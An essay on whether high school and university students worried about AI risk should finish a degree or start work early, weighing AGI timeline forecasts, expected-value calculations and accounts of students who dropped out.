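Harvard and MIT reject most of the very able students who apply. One EA Forum writer used records from their own high school to estimate that American applicants with test scores above the 99.5th percentile had perhaps a 20% chance of getting into any particular top college. The writer also found that the best quarter of students looked much the same at dozens of colleges. The exact number is uncertain because the records come from one school, but a rejection is clearly weak evidence about whether someone could do research.

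Some routes into the field don't depend on which college a student attends. Kairos also runs SPAR, a part-time online research fellowship whose autumn 2025 round had 309 participants in 55 countries. A student at a college with no safety group and no alignment researchers can apply from home, but admission is competitive. A 2026 round received 6,000 applications for somewhat more than 500 places, so roughly nine in ten applicants will not get in.

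## Whether short timelines favour starting work over studying

A pupil who is 16 now and finishes a degree in 2032 may be too late to help with AI risk if AI overtakes human experts before then, so some pupils wonder whether to skip university and start work. Few employers will take a 16-year-old full time, so most won't face this choice until 2028, when they leave school.

### What forecasters expect

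In his May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd describes three scenarios. In the fastest, people at the leading AI companies are right that AI will do AI research by itself within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, bottlenecks such as the cost of computing delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, possibly for decades. A 16-year-old today would still be studying when AGI arrived in the first scenario, graduate at about the time AI research became automated in the second, and have a long career in the third.

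The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved towards the first scenario this autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the subject, in 2026. Patel thinks AI is even better suited to AI research, because AI companies mainly want to know which of many possible changes improves a model, and AI can test those in bulk, whereas mathematicians mainly want new concepts, which AI rarely supplies.

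Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about how far AI researchers could speed up progress with a fixed supply of computer chips. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would give the student eight years of work after graduating, compared with none on Patel's forecast.

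Forecasts can also change a lot during a student's degree. Nikola Jurković, a recent Harvard graduate, expected AGI in about 20 years when he started college. By his final year his estimate had fallen to three years, and it later rose to five.

The philosopher Toby Ord concludes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for a wide range of dates. His median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. A degree that ends in 2032 would lose slightly more than 20%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

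### Why the young are told to plan for later dates

Some people argue for acting as if AGI is very close, because few others would be ready, so each person's work would count for more. Todd agrees this matters but points out that young people become more useful with time. He guesses that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Averaging the two arguments, he suggests aiming for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario, especially for younger people.

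Todd's comparison is less encouraging for someone still at school. A student who graduates in 2032 won't have ten years in government until 2042, long after AGI would arrive in his second scenario. By 2035 they would have three years' experience, which is useful but unlikely to multiply their influence by 100. They would get most of the gain he describes only if AGI took until about 2040 or later.

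Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, thinks people in AI safety should on the whole lean towards shorter timelines, partly because it is easier to switch from a shorter plan to a longer one than the reverse. But he thinks high school students should focus on longer timelines, even if they have the same forecast as everyone else.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good a person's effort would do (their leverage) if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start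 immediately may well manage this, but a pupil who will still be at school at the end of 2027 almost certainly can't.

The note acknowledges that its ranking of the dates might have been different if the estimates had been made on another day. That matters little for the pupil, who can do almost nothing by 2027 and so has little leverage in the 2027 case on any reasonable estimate. The agreement between Delaney and Forethought is weaker evidence than it looks, because Delaney commented on a draft of the note and cites it.

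One EA Forum writer adds that young people would have more time to contribute if governments or companies slowed AI down. Todd would welcome a pause of even a year or two, but that would only move AGI from 2030 to 2031 or 2032, when the student is finishing university. The student would need a longer slowdown to make use of the degree.

### The argument for starting now

A 2026 essay on policy careers, also on the EA Forum, takes nearly the opposite view. It predicts that the next one to four years will be critical and says that spending six years on a doctorate before doing anything useful "seems insane" if superintelligence is near. Most of a person's influence may come in a few short periods, as it did for people working on pandemics in March 2020, so it helps to be close to the decisions and able to move quickly. The writer has seen many people who knew very little become top experts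 on a narrow policy question in 12 months, and thinks many other motivated people could do the same.

The essay doesn't count the people who tried this and failed, or say whether any of those who succeeded were teenagers. Its best point for a pupil is that some questions in AI policy are so new and narrow that a focused person can read nearly everything about them in a few months. A 16-year-old could do much of that reading in the evenings without leaving school, though getting a government to listen would be harder.

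Trevor Levin, on the blog Multiplier, uses a two-year master's in public policy to show how much the choice between work and study depends on assumptions. In his example, the degree would take up 2027 and 2028 and make each later year of work 40% more valuable. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two choices would tie, because seven years of work without the degree would be worth 7 and five years with it would be worth 5 × 1.4 = 7.

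Levin then spreads the important decisions about AI over many years instead of using a single date, and getting the degree comes out ahead. Finally, he assumes that work before 2029 counts three times as much as work in the following eight years, and that work after 2036 counts a third as much, since more people will be tackling the problem by then. This puts 44% of the total weight before 2029, 24% in 2029–2032, 19% in 2033–2036 and 13% later. Starting work now comes out ahead under these assumptions, because a student would spend the most valuable years in class. Levin says the multipliers may be totally wrong. He is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's and probably won't go back.

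A 16-year-old can't use most of that 44% whatever they decide, because they will be at school until 2028. The useful comparison is between working from 2029 onwards and studying until the end of 2032. On Levin's weights, the worker would have 24 + 19 + 13 = 56 points of opportunity and the graduate 19 + 13 = 32. To break even, the degree would have to make each later year of work 75% more valuable, assuming the benefit lasted. It is much more likely to do that if the alternative is studying alone at home than if the student has a good AI safety job waiting at 18.

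### An expected-value calculation

The university freshman who advised students to find out why forecasters believe what they do also compared two plans. In the first, the student sprints, which means learning machine learning full time and trying to contribute as soon as possible. In the second, the student invests by staying at university, building foundations and perhaps doing some field-building. If p is the probability of short timelines and 1 − p the probability of medium ones, the freshman's numbers give:

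value of sprinting = 5p + 2(1 − p)

value of investing = 0p + 50(1 − p)

If short and long timelines are equally likely, sprinting is worth 3.5 and investing is worth 25. Sprinting is the better choice only if the student's probability of short timelines, p, is above 48/53, or about 91%. The freshman finds that much confidence worrying in itself.

The freshman also says the numbers are made up and that readers should try their own. Small changes to them matter a great deal:

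| Sprint, short timelines | Sprint, medium timelines | Invest, medium timelines | Sprint if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 2 | 50 | 71% |
| 20 | 2 | 15 | 39% |

With the last set of numbers, a student who thinks the two timelines are equally likely should sprint, because that option scores 11 against 7.5. Either change could be reasonable, the 20 for a strong programmer with a research job waiting and the 15 for someone who will graduate only a few years before AGI.

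For a high school student, the payoff from sprinting should probably fall too, because so much of a short timeline would pass before they left school. If sprinting is worth only 2 on either timeline and investing is worth 15 on the medium one, the threshold goes back up to 87%. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate that the choice depends on what a student could do at 18 as well as on when AGI will arrive.

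The calculation also leaves out plans that combine sprinting and investing. Suppose taking an easy degree and spending the spare time on AI safety is worth 14 on short timelines and 12 on medium ones. With the numbers in the last row of the table and even odds, this plan is worth 13, which beats both sprinting and investing. Someone who sprints and finds that AGI is further off than expected may also be able to start university at 21, so the sprint could be worth more than 2 on medium timelines. The calculation omits Todd's third scenario, which would usually favour the degree.

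### Students who left or thought about it

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared AGI might kill her before she graduated. As Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, she now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has no plans to return to MIT. Her case shows that leaving can work out, but students who left and found no job are less likely to make the news.

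Jurković sympathised with Blair's reasoning. He told reporters that if AI is going to automate a career by the end of the decade, each year at college shortens that career by a year. But he finished his degree for visa reasons. He avoided time-consuming courses, except obviously useful ones such as linear algebra and introductory statistics, and designed his own major to get out of the computer science requirements. He thinks this freed hundreds of hours for AI safety, including research and part-time work.

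He now thinks he cut slightly too much. His work involves a lot of statistics, and he wishes he had taken more advanced courses in it. A commenter on his account argued that very talented people may do more good through an occasional outstanding idea than through steady, useful work, and so might spend half their time on obscure theory. Few 18-year-olds can know whether they are that talented, but statistics seems worth studying either way.

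Jurković counts around ten students in Boston who have dropped out or taken leave because of AGI over three years. When friends ask whether they should do the same, he replies, "Drop out to do what?" He encourages anyone who has a full-time job in AI safety or a place on a programme like MATS to leave. He hesitates if the plan is to study alone and look for work, because a student can do both while enrolled without leaving a gap in their CV. Having a specific job or programme to go to is a good test for school leavers too, though a family paying full tuition should look for a cheaper option while the student waits for one.

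In *arguments for and against me dropping out*, a student who had finished a year of college had only a vague plan to do some kind of generalist work in AI safety, and called their own belief in short timelines "pretty unprincipled". They had put about 65% of their full effort into classes in the first semester and 40% in the second, and expected to put in about 15% in the next. A degree done with so little effort is worth less than the one most people picture when they advise against leaving. One reply suggested switching to an easier major, such as economics, which might take 15 hours a week and still provide a respectable degree if AI took longer than expected.

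In *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, a 19-year-old in the first year of a mathematics degree in Europe expected AGI to be doing their kind of work by around their graduation in 2027. They considered dropping out to train for a manual job and enjoy life for two or three years. A commenter who had left a master's because of AI advised against it. The commenter didn't regret leaving, but already had a bachelor's degree and hadn't left to improve their own life. They suggested that the student take a break, change subject or talk to a university adviser. Another commenter saw merit in leaving, but only for an opportunity the student was happy with.

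The manual job was less safe than the student assumed. A commenter who had lived in a country with high unemployment said that well-paid trades fill up quickly there and customers put off repairs. Todd thinks someone who is truly undecided between college and a trade now has a stronger reason to learn a complex physical skill. But he wouldn't tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because the pay gap is still large and may take a long time to close.

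### Preparing for an ordinary future

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks an AI catastrophe is very likely unless people solve some extremely hard problems, but he still tells readers to prepare for a normal life. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he argues that living as if there were no future can be fun for a week or a month but soon feels empty. He adds that people who haven't planned for a normal future become anxious as it approaches, and may find it hard to admit a mistake once they have given up too much. Mowshowitz had seen some people make drastic choices because they expected the world to end, and thought they had mostly picked up the belief from people around them.

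He also warns against taking on large debts in the hope of never repaying them. This applies to students who borrow for an expensive college because they expect AGI to make money irrelevant, since they may still have to repay the loans.

Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and teacher, is much less worried. In *Don't Believe The Hype!*, he describes an email from an 18-year-old who was preparing for college and feared that AI would leave him nothing useful to do. Ng replied that there would be plenty of work for decades, and encouraged him to work hard and learn to build with AI. Ng believes AGI is decades away or longer, partly because companies still have to customise AI heavily even for ordinary tasks such as screening job applications. The customisation AI needs now is weak evidence of how much it will need in 2032, and even Erdil, the more sceptical guest in Patel's debate, expects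 full automation much sooner than Ng does. Ng's advice to the student would still make sense if AGI arrived in 2035.

A degree might even become more valuable to employers for a while. On the EA Forum, someone finishing a doctorate told an undergraduate that employers often set applicants a sample task, but will learn less from these tasks as AI helps everyone do them well. This is plausible, but grades could also lose value if students use AI for their coursework, and employers could test applicants in person instead. The doctoral student strongly advised almost everyone against dropping out without an excellent alternative.

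### Choices a student can reverse

A school leaver with a good offer of work doesn't always have to give up university to take it, because many universities let students defer their place for a year. This suits someone with a definite plan for the year, such as a fellowship or a job. A student should get the university's agreement in writing and check that any scholarship will be held. Deferring without a plan is harder to justify if timelines are short, because it delays graduation until 2033.

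Someone who has already started university can instead take a leave of absence to try full-time work before deciding whether to finish. Some universities allow long leaves, such as Levin's four years. Others allow much less time, and international students may lose their visa when they stop studying.

Graduating early is safer but gains less. An American student who finishes in three years could start work in 2031 and save a year's tuition. Exam credits earned in high school sometimes make this possible. Without them, the student has to take more courses each term, which uses up the hours that Jurković kept for research.

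These options differ most when a forecast turns out to be wrong. Someone who takes a year's leave for a job in AI safety can return to their degree a year behind their friends if they dislike the work or AGI looks further away, while someone who has withdrawn may have to apply again.
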